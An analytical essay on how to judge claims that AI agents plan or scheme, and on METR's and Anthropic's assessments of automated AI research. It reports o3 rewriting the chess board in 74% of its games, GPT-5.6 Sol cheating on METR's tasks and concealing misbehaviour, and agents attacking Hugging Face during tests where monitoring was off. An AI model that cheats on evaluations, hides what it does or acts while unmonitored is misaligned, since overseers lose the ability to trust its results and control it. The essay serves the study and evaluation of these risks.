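Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, mainly criticise research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI system to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Their argument also applies to planning, because in both cases people attribute an inner process to a system that has done something impressive.

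A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This looked like a new compound word, but she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Her trainers treated the most impressive examples as evidence and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" repeated the same few requests for an orange. He might have learned only that signing a lot would eventually bring food, much as an agent in training can learn whatever raises its score.

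Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers instructed them to, which shows only that models follow instructions. In others, a model receives two conflicting goals and sometimes follows the more alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the model would waver in the same way between two harmless options, such as two desserts.

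Critics also object to inferring a model's beliefs or desires from a role it plays. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly, and even improvises new scenes, has not revealed any wish to commit crimes. The objection is weaker when the inference is about abilities, because an actor who picks a real lock on stage can pick locks.

Parts of the critique have good replies. Some of the studies claimed only that a behaviour can happen, and an anecdote is enough to show that. Some researchers also counted how often the behaviour occurred. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim that o3 often cheats. They do not deny that scheming is possible, and they ask for better methods because they take the risk seriously.

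The incidents of 2026 are a stronger reply, and they address much of the complaint about anecdotes and contrived scenarios. No researcher wrote a story in which an attack was the obvious next move. There were also many agents, and investigators could count how many took part. The complaint about interpretation still stands, because the published motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a language model's reading of their reasoning text.

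Applied to planning, the critique suggests that someone who finds an ingenious step in a log should ask how often the agent takes such steps, whether it also takes them when they serve no purpose, and whether the prompt suggested them. Even these sceptics accept that agents pursue intermediate goals without instruction, and they give the example of a coding agent that decides by itself to download a library.

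### When it is reasonable to attribute a plan

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that treating something as having beliefs and goals is justified when this reliably predicts its behaviour. His approach offers a way to talk about a system's plans without first settling what goes on inside it. Someone playing against a chess program could try to predict its moves from its circuits or code, but will do far better by assuming that it wants to win and will choose good moves.

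Summerfield and colleagues cite Dennett's intentional stance as a source of error, because people adopt it too readily toward animals and machines. Their view is compatible with Dennett's, since he requires successful prediction, and a trainer who only explains an animal's signs after seeing them hasn't predicted anything.

To apply this to an agent, a tester would choose a situation where a planner and a routine would act differently, and write down both predictions in advance. For example, the tester could warn the coding agent that the Excel library is missing before it starts. If the agent writes the Excel export anyway, the prediction based on treating it as a planner was wrong.

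An agent may pass this test in some situations and fail it in others. For example, someone who treated the agents that wrote the two rejected AI research papers as planners would have predicted their next repair well but their next day's work badly.

The usual objection to Dennett is that a system could behave just like a planner while doing something different inside. A giant table listing the right action for every possible situation would pass any behavioural test. Nobody could build such a table for open-ended work, so broad success in new situations is good evidence that a system isn't using one. The objection is more serious when the test situations are few and similar, because a much smaller set of stored responses could cover them. Measurements of a model's internal activity are most useful in such cases.

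We can also predict accurately what an agent is trying to do without knowing much about whether it will succeed. A beginner at chess wants to win, and an opponent can use this to predict many of the beginner's moves, including the bad ones.

### METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers have to act before philosophers agree, so they set thresholds and decide case by case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability, defines the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement as fully automated AI research and development. Version 2 of the framework gives two possible signs of this. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a faster pace of progress, sustained for several months, in which a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

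METR judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet this threshold. METR had tried to measure Sol's time horizon but detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
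| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these estimates robust, so it based its conclusion instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the existing state of the art in software and research tasks. METR's conclusion that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated research also depends on its view that models at about that level can't enable it.

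That judgement is reasonable, but much of it is expert opinion. The benchmark scores are measurements, though METR didn't make them. A trend shows what a typical new model should be able to do and can't rule out an unusually large jump. But the threshold is so high that METR could have underestimated Sol considerably and still reached the right answer. The later study in which Sol repeated most of the earlier research agents' mistakes also supports METR's conclusion.

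Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use had caught this. The next month, agents attacked Hugging Face during tests on which OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software. Most of these agents ran on a model other than Sol, but the episode shows that METR's reasoning applies only when the monitoring is running.

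As a condition of METR's access, OpenAI had to approve the published summary and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a different kind of threshold, which has two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that automated research plausibly explains the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

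Neither condition requires an agent to work alone, so an announcement that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is weak evidence of autonomous capability.

Anthropic's evidence has changed over the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic based its February risk report on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and that much of this evidence was not public. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it didn't account for how AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

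In August Anthropic said that its models had not reached its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement was about how fast research was moving.

The best public measurement is the rate at which Anthropic's models' scores rise on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Infobae, METR estimates that this rate was 1.9 times as high after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from this measurement whether Anthropic has crossed it.

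METR also warns that the index covers easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

Deciding what caused the acceleration takes more judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. Much of METR's reasoning on this question is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not end the dispute.

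Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers. Overall progress combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

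She then assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

With the same computing power, algorithms improve three times as fast only if labour increases ninefold. Her range of two to three therefore implies a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She raises this to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

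The agreement doesn't strongly support either number. METR considers the staff estimates very weak evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, her range would fall from 4–9 to about 3–5 before the final adjustment.

In a stock market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as deciding this "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Acting on a forecast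 gives Anthropic time to strengthen its safeguards before the models arrive, but the decision then rests mainly on the company's expectations about models that outsiders can't test.
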